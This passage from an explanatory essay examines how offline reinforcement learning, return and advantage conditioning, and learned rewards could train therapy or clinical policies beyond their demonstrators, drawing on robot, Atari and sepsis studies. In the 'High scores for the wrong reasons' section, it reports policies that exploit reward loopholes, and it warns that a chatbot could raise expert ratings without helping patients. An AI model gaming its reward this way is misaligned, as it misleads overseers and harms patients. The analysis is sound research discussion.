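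A baseline also reduces the amount of data needed. If it explains 25% of the variance in outcomes, the effective share at *β* = *σ*/2 rises from 2% to 5%. However, it doesn't help compare two replies in the same state, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor. The weights are still affected by luck that comes after the reply, and they still favor replies with variable results.

Averaging reduces both problems if it is done before taking the exponential. The target policy uses an action's expected advantage, so the clinic should average the outcomes of comparable cases before computing a weight. With *n* cases in each average, the noise variance falls by a factor of *n* and the effective share becomes exp(−*σ*²/*nβ*²). At *β* = *σ*/2, averages of 100 cases keep 96% of the data instead of 2%. They also reduce the bonus for variability to a hundredth of its size, so the clone in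 the last example again favors the steady treatment. Reaching 90:10 for a reply that is better by 0.1*σ* still takes nearly 500 cases per average to keep even 37% of the data.

A clinic can easily average by therapist. If the therapist effect is 5% and each therapist has 100 patients, weighting therapists by their estimated skill with *β* = 1.2 points keeps an effective 37% of the data and gains 0.2 SD. Weighting single episodes loses the same amount of data but gains only 0.05 SD. Averaging by reply is much harder, because no two conversations are alike and the clinic needs a model to decide which moments are comparable. Peng and colleagues do part of this with a learned value function, which replaces some of the luck in each recorded result with a prediction. Their results were somewhat worse when they used the recorded totals alone.

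### Asking for a good outcome

Another approach, return conditioning, gives the outcome to the model as an input. The developer writes the final result at the top of each transcript, such as "this patient improved by 12 points," and trains a clone to predict the therapist's replies from that line and the conversation. To use the clone, the developer puts a good result at the top and lets the model continue. *RvS* (2021) describes this method together with similar ones that specify a particular goal instead of a score. Return conditioning seems to waste no data, because the model learns from failures as well as successes.

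Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that this is another form of weighting. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model that is asked for outcome *y* follows the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s, y) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(y \mid s,a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

Each action is weighted by how often it led to *y*, relative to how often *y* happened overall. If the noise is bell-shaped and equally large for every action, asking for an outcome *z* SDs above average is almost the same as exponential weighting with *β* = *σ*/*z*. If one reply is better than another by 0.1*σ*, asking for an outcome two SDs above average shifts an even choice between them to 55:45. To reach 90:10, the developer would have to ask for an improvement 22 SDs above average. In the running example, that is about 132 points more improvement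 than average, on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 27.

Return conditioning also fails to separate luck from skill. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling game that has three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third also loses on average. The demonstrator picks among them at random. A third of the episodes that pay exactly 1 come from the second action, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses that action a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data can't fix this, because the model has correctly learned how often each action led to a reward of 1. Similarly, a therapy model conditioned on an improvement of 17 points would choose the confrontational treatment from the earlier example 65% of the time.

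Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to the best policy if the environment is nearly deterministic, the record contains enough episodes with the requested return, and the developer knows what return to request. One of their counterexamples shows how the method can underuse an excellent action that is rare in the record. Suppose one treatment succeeds 90% of the time but therapists use it for only 10% of patients, and the usual treatment succeeds 10% of the time. Each treatment then produces half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success uses each half the time. It succeeds with 50% of patients, when always using the better treatment would succeed with 90%.

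They also show that return conditioning generally can't combine the good parts of different episodes, even with unlimited data. For example, if one therapist starts treatment well and another finishes it well, the record may contain no course of therapy that both started and finished well.

In the two-treatment example, the model still does far better than the therapists, who succeed with only 18% of patients. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains why this method helps in some cases and hurts in others. It hurts when the definition of success differs from what the developer wants. In the gambling game, defining success as "a reward of exactly 1" ignores how much the gamble can lose. If success is exactly the goal, such as recovery from depression, conditioning on it improves on the demonstrators, but the improvement can be tiny when actions have little influence on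 the outcome.

For a single decision, weighting cases by their outcomes raises the success rate by the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their average. In the earlier example, where patients recover in 55% of well-conducted treatments and 45% of the others, conditioning the model on recovery raises the recovery rate only from 50% to 50.5%.

### Removing luck from the request

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested result only if knowing the result gives no information about the environment's random events. A patient's final score doesn't meet this condition, because a very good score suggests some good luck along the way. Their method, ESPER, conditions on an average return instead. It learns to sort episodes into groups so that an episode's group helps predict the demonstrator's actions but not the environment's responses. It then labels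 each episode with its group's average return and trains the clone on those labels.

The table shows each method's best performance on the gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent that moves at random, and on the number puzzle 2048. The maximum is 1 in each case.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL, which learns a value function | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
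| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The quality of ESPER's labels is limited by the quality of its groups, and nobody appears to have tried it on therapy. A simple version for a clinic would label every transcript with its therapist's average outcome over many patients. If the clinic assigns patients at random, any one patient's luck has almost no effect on that label.

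### Advantage-conditioned robots

Robotics companies now use a similar idea on a large scale, but with the advantage of each action instead of the return of the whole episode. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, Physical Intelligence's RECAP method. The robot policy is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

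RECAP trains a separate value function to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. During fine-tuning, it compares the predicted value before an action with the value 50 steps (about one second) later and accounts for the time spent. If the result is above a threshold, the policy's input for that moment includes the text "Advantage: positive," and otherwise "Advantage: negative." The policy learns from all the data, good and bad, and when deployed, it always gets the positive label.

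The threshold sets how selective the label is. Amin and colleagues generally let about 40% of the robot's own attempts count as positive in fine-tuning. They allowed only 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, because the human demonstrations for that task produced a reliable but slow policy. The actions a person takes to correct the robot always count as positive. The method assumes these corrections are good and does not check them against a learned value function.

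The robots first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then practiced each task and retrained. Each round of practice had 300 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, and 960 for assembling boxes. On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates rose above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test that required the shirt's collar to face up, the policy succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

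Amin and colleagues also trained a policy with advantage-weighted regression on the same robot data. It folded T-shirts and shorts with a reasonable success rate, but much more slowly than the policy trained with advantage labels. Their explanation is that weighting effectively discards much of the data, while labels let the policy learn from all of it. But the comparison covers only one task, and the weighted policy started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so the difference may not come entirely from the weighting.

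Other groups have adopted both methods. *WCM* (2026) uses advantage-weighted regression and RECAP for its tests on real robots, because new attempts are slow and can damage the arm. *SOP* (2026) applies RECAP to several tasks at once. Its shared policy succeeded as often as a specialized one at restocking a freezer (75%) and slightly less often at restocking an open cooler (80% against 86%). *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses RECAP as a baseline and labels the top 30% of moments as positive. *GigaBrain-0.5M\** (2026) conditions the policy on predictions of value and future states, which give it more information than a label would.

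Learned advantages can separate good demonstrations from bad ones when the difference is large. *AWLS* (2026) mixed clean demonstrations of simulated hand movements with an equal number that had random errors added. The learned weights were 2.1 to 2.6 times as large for clean actions as for noisy ones, so clean actions made up about 70% of the weighted data.

But a policy may ignore the advantage it receives. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tested, on 20 simulated tasks, an older method that conditions the policy on the advantage as a number. Raising or lowering the requested advantage had essentially no effect on performance. A developer should therefore check that changing the advantage input changes what the policy does.

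Therapy would be a much harder test than folding shirts. Suppose a clinic labels each reply positive if the patient ends up doing better than predicted. Replies proposing the diary then get a positive label 52% of the time, and other replies 49.5%, so asking the model for positive replies raises the share that propose the diary from 20% to 20.8%. If the labels reflected each reply's true advantage, the model would always propose the diary.

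RECAP can also exaggerate the effect of the label after training, using the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s, \text{positive})}{\mu(a \mid s)}\right)^{k}$$

With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary labeled policy, and larger values push it further toward actions associated with positive labels. The exaggeration comes after the model has averaged over the record, so it doesn't concentrate the training data on a few lucky patients. But when one of two equally common replies is better by 0.1*σ*, labels based on final outcomes would require a *k* of about 28 to favor it 90:10. Amin and colleagues used values between 1.5 and 2.5 and found that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive. A *k* of 28 would also magnify small errors in the model's probabilities, so a clinic would need better estimates of the advantages.

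## What does a learned reward or value function add?

A clinic can train a second model alongside the policy to estimate how much each reply helps. This can be a value function fitted to recorded outcomes, as in offline reinforcement learning, or a reward model fitted to outcomes, rankings or expert ratings. The policy then shifts toward replies that the second model scores highly. Either method can in principle produce a policy better than every demonstrator. But both rely on an estimate of patients' results, so a policy can raise its score through errors in the estimate as well as by helping patients.

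### One therapist's opening and another's ending

Suppose treatment has two stages. The therapist first tries to win the patient's trust and then works on the symptoms. Therapist E is good at the first stage and therapist F at the second.

| | Patients who trust the therapist after the opening | Recovery with trust | Recovery without trust | Recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist E | 80% | 50% | 20% | 44% |
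| Therapist F | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |

If the two therapists have equal caseloads, an exact clone of both would achieve a 47% recovery rate, and a clone of F alone would achieve 50%. Ranking the two openings by patients' final results would favor F's opening, because F's patients recover more often.

Offline reinforcement learning works backward from the end. The value of an action in the last stage is the average outcome that followed it. The value of an earlier action is the average value of the states it leads to, assuming that the policy takes the best action from there:

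$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state. F's ending is better for both kinds of patients, so a patient who trusts the therapist has a value of 80% and one who does not has a value of 30%. E's opening is then worth 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, and F's is worth 50%. The resulting policy uses E's opening and F's ending and cures 70% of patients, although no patient in the record received that combination.

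The calculation assumes that the first stage affects the outcome only through trust. If F's ending depends on something F explains in the opening, combining it with E's opening may fail, like the mixture of two panic treatments described earlier. A therapy model also can't look up its state in a table. If the state is the whole conversation, E's patients and F's patients never share a state at which E's opening could be joined to F's ending. The value function has to generalize across conversations that are similar in the ways that matter, and much of the risk is that it will get those similarities wrong.

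### Replies that nobody tried

A value function can score any reply, including one that no therapist in the record gave, but its score for such a reply is a guess. A system that learns by trial and error would try the reply and use the result to correct the guess, but offline reinforcement learning can't do this because it learns only from the record.

Choosing the reply with the highest estimated value adds an upward bias. Suppose ten replies are equally good, the clinic estimates each one's value from 100 patients, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 6 points. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 0.9 points too high on average. The backward calculation carries this error into the estimates for the previous decision, where choosing the highest adds another. With one such choice per session and independent errors of the same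 size, the predicted improvement after twelve sessions would be about 11 points too high.

The usual remedy is pessimism, where the algorithm lowers its estimates most for actions with few examples. Suppose it subtracts two standard errors from each estimate. An unusual reply estimated at 7 points from four patients drops to 1. The activity diary, estimated at 5.3 points from 400 patients, drops to 4.7. Therapists' usual reply, estimated at 5.0 points from 10,000 patients, drops only to 4.9, so the algorithm chooses it. The diary would need more than 800 examples to score higher. Pessimism protects patients from replies that only appear to be better, but it also misses small real improvements, and most improvements in therapy are probably small.

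### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared worst-case guarantees for the two approaches. Suppose each episode's total reward is between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound how far each policy falls short of the best one by

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N} \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C\,S\,H}{N}} + \frac{C\,S\,H}{N}$$

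*S* is the number of possible states, *H* the length of the task and *N* the number of recorded actions. *C* measures how badly the record covers the best policy. It is 1 if the demonstrators were optimal, and about 10 if an action the best policy needs is ten times rarer in the record than under that policy. More data shrinks both terms for offline reinforcement learning but only the second term for cloning.

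If the demonstrators are optimal and the task has no special structure, neither imitation learning nor offline reinforcement learning can do better than the other. Offline reinforcement learning has an advantage even with near-optimal demonstrators when only a few moments are critical. For example, a robot can approach a cup in many ways but has to grip it precisely. Rewards help the policy learn quickly that most approaches are fine.

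Kumar and colleagues tested these ideas with CQL, a pessimistic method, on simulated robot tasks. The table gives success rates. For the last column, they used the same amount of data as for the others, but from demonstrators that sometimes failed.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
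| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The failed attempts helped because they showed what happens after a mistake and how to recover. Without tuning, CQL was generally no better than cloning. With demonstrations from people, tuned CQL was better than cloning at hammering (78% against 71%), worse at opening a door (79% against 86%) and about equal at handling a pen.

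Therapy has some of the features that favor offline reinforcement learning. It is long, its final score has a fixed range, and some moments, such as a first mention of suicide, are surely more critical than others. But the "noisy data" in this research comes from demonstrators who vary their actions in simulators where the same action nearly always has the same result, whereas therapy outcomes depend mostly on the patient. Almost every therapy conversation is also unique, so *S* is far larger than *N* and the formulas provide no guarantee.

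More recent successes have mostly come from letting the policy gather new experience. The robots that learned to fold laundry from advantage labels practiced each task between rounds of training. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a learner that follows its demonstrator only while the demonstrator seems to be doing better. It can outperform a mediocre demonstrator, and it earned up to 130% more reward than an ordinary trial-and-error learner. But it also has to practice in the environment, which rules it out for real patients.

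### Learning a reward from rankings

People can often say which of two performances was better without being able to say what a perfect one would look like. T-REX, a method that Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turns such rankings into a reward. A neural network gives every state a score *r*(*s*), and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the total for demonstration *i*. The model's probability that demonstration *j* ranks above demonstration *i* is

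$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

If two demonstrations have totals of 1 and 2, the second should rank higher 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the actual rankings. A policy then trains in a simulator to maximize its total.

A reward learned from ranked demonstrations can train a policy that outperforms the best demonstrator. For example, if three clumsy robots walk one, two and three meters, a reward proportional to distance fits their ranking, and training a policy on it encourages walking much farther than three meters. But a reward for resembling the third robot fits the ranking just as well and doesn't encourage walking any farther than that robot did. The network could learn either reward, depending on how it generalizes.

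T-REX learned to play eight Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations per game and outperformed the best demonstration in seven of them. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. When the demonstrations came from human novices, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games.

D-REX needs no human rankings. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained an ordinary clone, then made it act at random more and more often. They assumed that more randomness means worse performance, so they could generate as many ranked examples as they wanted. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On a simulated running robot, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration.

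For a therapy model, random word choices would quickly turn replies into gibberish. A reward learned from a ranking that places less noisy replies higher would favor fluent sentences, which the clone already produces. It would also favor any mistake that most therapists share, because the clone makes that mistake most often without added noise. Pan and colleagues also object that performance in complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases.

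A clinic could instead rank courses of therapy by outcome and use T-REX. In a test with nine demonstrations of a hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairwise rankings. If a clinic ranks pairs of patients with different therapists by outcome, the better therapist's patient will rank second about 43% of the time with a therapist effect of 5%, and 47% of the time with an effect of 1%. To get the error rate below 15%, the clinic would have to rank therapists by their average results over about 73 patients each with the 5% effect, or 380 with the 1% effect. Random errors cancel out over many pairs, so T-REX could tolerate more of them with a large record than with nine demonstrations, but systematic errors, such as those from easy caseloads, would remain.

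T-REX also worked when researchers took demonstrations from a program that was still learning and ranked its later attempts above its earlier ones. This ranking method wouldn't work for therapists, because their results don't clearly improve with experience.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Several of the Atari policies scored well without playing well. In Pong, T-REX's learned reward favored long games, so the policy kept the ball in play without winning by much. In Q\*bert, D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole in the game's own scoring that gives almost unlimited points.

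Small errors in a reward also add up. Brown and colleagues prove in their theory of D-REX that the new policy will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator is worse than the best policy by more than a certain margin. This margin grows with the reward's largest error and the length of the task. Suppose a learned reward for therapy is wrong by at most 0.001 PHQ-9 points per reply. Over 900 replies, each policy's estimated total can be off by 0.9 points, and a comparison of two policies by 1.8. This is more than the 1.3-point gap between an average therapist and one who is one standard deviation better, even with a therapist effect of 5%.

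Extrapolation makes this danger worse in therapy. If better therapists interrupt less, a learned reward may give its highest score to a chatbot that hardly says anything. No therapist in the record was that quiet, so the record can't be used to correct the score. A penalty for departing from the demonstrators' behavior limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy can improve on them.

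### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Doctors often choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and a drug lowers the risk of death in both groups.

| | Number given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 of 100 | 40% | 50% |
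| Mildly ill | 20 of 100 | 5% | 10% |
| All patients | 100 of 200 | 33% | 18% |

Suppose a drug helps every patient, but those who receive it die at almost twice the rate of those who don't, because doctors give it mainly to the patients most likely to die. If the record includes severity, a value function can compare equally ill patients and learn to favor giving the drug. Without severity, it will learn to favor withholding the drug, and more data will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

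A therapist might likewise add sessions, call between appointments or write a safety plan for a patient who seems in danger. These patients will have worse outcomes on average. If the therapist noticed the danger in the patient's face, the transcript shows only the extra help and the bad result. Assigning patients to therapists at random doesn't remove this confounding, because each therapist still decides whom to help more. A clinic would have to randomize the action itself or record what the therapist noticed.

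### Testing a new policy on old records

A clinic would like to know whether a new policy is better before using it on patients. The standard approach, importance sampling, reweights old cases to resemble what the new policy would have done:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Y_n \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each patient's outcome *Y<sub>n</sub>* counts more if the new policy *π* was more likely than the clinicians' policy *μ* to take the recorded actions. If the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, a single recorded action that differs from its choice reduces the patient's weight to zero.

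Over a long treatment, almost no patients will have received every reply that a new therapy policy would have given. If the policy matches the therapist on 99% of replies, the chance that it matches on all 900 replies in a course of therapy is about 1 in 8,500. A clinic with 10,000 recorded courses would be judging the policy on roughly one patient.

The few remaining cases can also be misleading. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so hardly any of their cases match the policy. Their deaths drop out of the calculation, so the policy gets an excellent score.

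Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a value function for the new policy and averages its predictions over patients' starting states. It doesn't need patients' whole treatments to match the policy's choices, but it relies on the same kind of estimate the test was supposed to check.

### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Sepsis has become the main medical test of offline reinforcement learning because the right doses are uncertain, doctors choose them every few hours, and hospitals keep detailed records.

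*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the researchers trained it on 17,083 patients from Boston, divided each stay into four-hour blocks, and assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states. Grouping patients into states lets the system combine parts of different patients' treatments, but it treats everyone in the same state as alike.

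Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the system's choices were reliably better than clinicians' on average. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctor's doses happened to match the recommendations. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time.

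No patient had received treatment from the system, so all of these results came from old records. The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched its recommendations is weak evidence, because a doctor may depart from a typical dose when a patient is not responding. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four kinds of importance sampling on sepsis records and concluded that all of them were unreliable for this problem. Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complained more broadly that such research had received little oversight.

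A trial registration on the website Syfrah describes later testing of the AI Clinician in two stages. In the first, off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations for real cases. In the second, it runs at the bedside in four British intensive care units. These stages can show whether the recommendations are safe and whether doctors accept them, but it would take a randomized trial to show that they save lives.

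### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second one, vasopressin. In the most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients from California to make only this decision, choosing every hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

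The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. In hours when the doctor's decision agreed with the policy, the odds of death were 19% lower after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because it covers many more hospitals and the researchers tested their result rigorously. But the association was no longer significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. An unrecorded factor could also explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. Plausible candidates are the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, neither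 of which was in the data.

Exact matches were rare here too. The policy recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors also gave it at some point, but only 14% of them got it in the recommended hour.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, criticize the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each reduction in norepinephrine. The policy could gain these points every hour for up to five days, so more than 20 small reductions could outweigh a death. Starting vasopressin lets doctors lower the norepinephrine dose, so a policy could learn to start it early for that reason alone. They also note that the apparent benefit is larger than randomized trials would suggest. In pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). However, those trials did not test this policy's timing, and some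 of their subgroup results support starting early.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomized trial, now under way, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between a low and a high norepinephrine threshold for adding vasopressin. The trial does not test the learned policy, but it should help show whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives.

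### A gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how easily a learned policy can seem better than doctors. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to train policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots. The outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6.

With a standard reward, one policy appeared slightly better than the doctors. With an added penalty for early deterioration, the apparent gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0002) but only about 0.06 points on the disability scale. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from what doctors knew at admission and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The gain fell by three quarters and was no longer significant, and it disappeared for disability after one year.

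With a perfect value function, subtracting what was predictable at admission would have lowered both policies' estimated values equally, because both treat the same patients. The gap between them changed, which suggests that the value function had attributed differences in patients' initial severity of illness to the policy.

Evaluating the policies by importance sampling left an effective sample of about 94 of the 44,894 patients (0.21%). The values learned during the policies' own training overstated the gain by a factor of 5 to 131 compared with fitted Q-evaluation.

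The study does not rule out that offline reinforcement learning could help stroke patients. Subtracting the prediction may have removed up to about a quarter of any real benefit. The hospitals also followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve, and there were only two decisions per patient. A clinic whose therapists differ little in their results would also have a small possible gain and a high risk of seeing gains that aren't real.

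### Can expert ratings replace outcomes?

Many of these problems come from using outcomes, so a clinic might ask experts to rate sessions instead. A rating arrives within days, applies to one session rather than a whole course of therapy, and doesn't depend on whether the patient later loses a job. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in intensive care, learning a reward from preferences over written accounts of patients' treatment.

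Therapists' rated competence barely predicts how patients do. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*, combined 36 studies and found an average correlation with outcome of 0.07 for competence and 0.02 for adherence to the treatment manual. Neither differed significantly from zero, though competence seemed to matter more in treating depression. A 2020 meta-analysis of therapy for children and adolescents by Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar found a correlation of about 0.1 for adherence and almost none for competence.

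A low correlation with outcomes does not show that a rating measures skill poorly. Even a perfect measure of a therapist's overall skill would correlate only 0.22 with individual patients' outcomes if the therapist effect is 5%, and 0.10 if it is 1%. A correlation of 0.07 could come from a poor measure of a skill that matters or from a good measure of one that matters little. If that correlation were causal, keeping the 10% of sessions with the highest ratings would improve outcomes by about 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on the PHQ-9, compared with 0.5 points from keeping the 10% of episodes with the best outcomes when the therapist effect is 5%.

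But the correlation may not be causal. A therapist looks more competent with a patient who is already improving, does the homework and answers questions thoughtfully. Raters can't easily separate the therapist's skill from the patient's cooperation.

The same problem arises when researchers use large archives to learn which parts of a session help. *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank et al., 2020) analyzed about 90,000 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy delivered by text message to more than 17,000 patients. The study trained a model to sort therapists' statements into 24 categories, such as setting an agenda, giving praise or using a technique meant to change thoughts and behavior. More use of change techniques was associated with higher odds of improvement (odds ratio 1.11), and more talk unrelated to therapy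 was associated with lower odds (0.89). An odds ratio of 1.11 is the difference between a 50% chance of improvement and about a 53% chance.

With so many patients, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a therapist can spend more time on change techniques with a patient who arrives on time and ready to work, and may need more small talk with one who is withdrawn. A reward built from these associations would train a chatbot to use more techniques with everyone, including patients with whom therapists had good reason to use fewer.

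Optimizing for ratings would also weaken any correlation between ratings and patient outcomes. The existing correlations come from human therapists, who set an agenda or summarize a patient's words partly because they have understood the patient. A chatbot trained for high ratings can learn to do both without that understanding. Ratings seem safer for ruling out bad replies than for finding the best ones, since an expert can recognize that a chatbot has encouraged an eating disorder without waiting for the patient's final score.

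## What does delay cost, and can early measures help?

An expert can rate a session within days, but a patient's final score may take months. Because of this delay, a single score has to be used to evaluate hundreds of decisions, each round of learning takes months, and many patients leave before anyone records their outcome. Early measures, such as the symptom score at the fourth session, can reduce these problems, but a policy trained on an early measure may improve that measure without improving the outcome.

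### One score for 900 replies

Suppose a clinic wants to know what one technique is worth. It chooses at random which patients receive the technique and compares the two groups' final scores. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the technique's effect in SDs of outcome. The last column of the table assumes ten therapists who each take 60 new patients a year.

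| Effect on the final outcome | In PHQ-9 points | Patients per group | Years to enroll both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 SD | 1.3 | 314 | 1 |
| 0.1 SD | 0.6 | 1,570 | 5 |
| 0.05 SD (the activity diary) | 0.3 | 6,300 | 21 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.12 | 39,000 | 130 |

The clinic can test 20 techniques on the same patients by randomizing each technique independently, so that each patient gets about half of them, and estimating all 20 effects from their final scores. This works if the effects roughly add up. On average, one in 20 useless techniques will still seem to make a difference.

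The effect of a single reply is too small for a clinic to detect. With a therapist effect of 5%, patients of a therapist one SD above average improve by an extra 1.3 points each, over about 900 replies. If every reply contributed equally, each would add 0.0015 points, and detecting that would take about 250 million patients per group. A clinic can only learn about kinds of replies that recur across many patients, so it needs a way to decide which replies are of the same kind.

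### Four rounds a year

At Goldberg's counseling center, treatment averaged 13 weeks. A clinic that waits for a full course of results before each policy change can change its policy about four times a year. A model that writes code gets test results in minutes. At ten minutes a round, it could complete 144 rounds in a day, which would take the clinic 36 years.

Shorter treatment speeds this up somewhat. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) evaluated two new English services, in Doncaster and the London borough of Newham. Most patients in Doncaster received guided self-help by telephone, and the median time from first to last session there was eight weeks, which would allow six rounds a year.

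But a clinic may care about lasting results, which take longer to observe. The Newham service contacted former patients an average of 42 weeks after their last session. Of those who replied, 57% had recovered by the end of treatment, but 42% still counted as recovered at follow-up. A clinic that waited for this measure would get about one round a year.

A small clinic spends more time enrolling patients than waiting for outcomes. Testing a technique that improves outcomes by 0.1 SD takes 3,140 patients, which the ten therapists would need about five years to enroll. Waiting for the last patient to finish adds only three months. An online service that could enroll as many patients in a week would spend nearly all of its time waiting. Early measures would therefore speed up learning most at large services.

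### Patients who leave no final score

The longer a clinic waits to measure outcomes, the fewer patients it can measure. Newham had a last-session depression score for 88% of patients who attended at least twice, but only 36% of those eligible answered the later survey.

Patients with missing final results tend to be the ones who did badly. Clark and colleagues could show this because both services collected outcomes on two schedules. Patients filled in short depression and anxiety questionnaires at every session, so nearly everyone had a last score, including those who quit. They filled in a longer symptom questionnaire and one about employment only occasionally, and many had no final result on these. Patients with complete data on the occasional questionnaires improved, on average, 1.72 times as much on the short ones as patients without it.

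In Newham, 56% of patients had a final result on the longer symptom questionnaire. If they improved 1.72 times as much as the rest, the recorded average would be 23% too high. A policy with more dropouts can therefore look better than it is, like therapist C in the earlier example. If the error were the same for every policy, it wouldn't distort comparisons between them.

Online treatment loses even more patients to follow-up. In *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021) studied 6,701 people who started MindSpot's five-lesson course. At the end, 36% gave no symptom scores, including 10% of those who finished all five lessons and 95% of those who finished only one. Statistical methods that did not account for how far people got in the course and how ill they were at the start underestimated the missing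 patients' final symptoms by as much as 39%.

Checking such estimates requires finding the patients who dropped out. *Wish You Were Here*, an earlier study of online therapy, compared several methods' estimates with the actual scores of missing participants whom the researchers reached again. A clinic could do the same with a random sample of its dropouts.

### Final results or feedback at every step?

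Theorists have studied how much harder it is to learn from a final result than from feedback on every step. In their basic model, each action adds some amount to the final result. A learner with step feedback sees each amount, while one with outcome feedback sees only the total.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, recover the hidden amounts by regression. They look for the reward function whose values, added up over each recorded episode, come closest to the episode's result:

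$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( Y_n - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) \Big)^2$$

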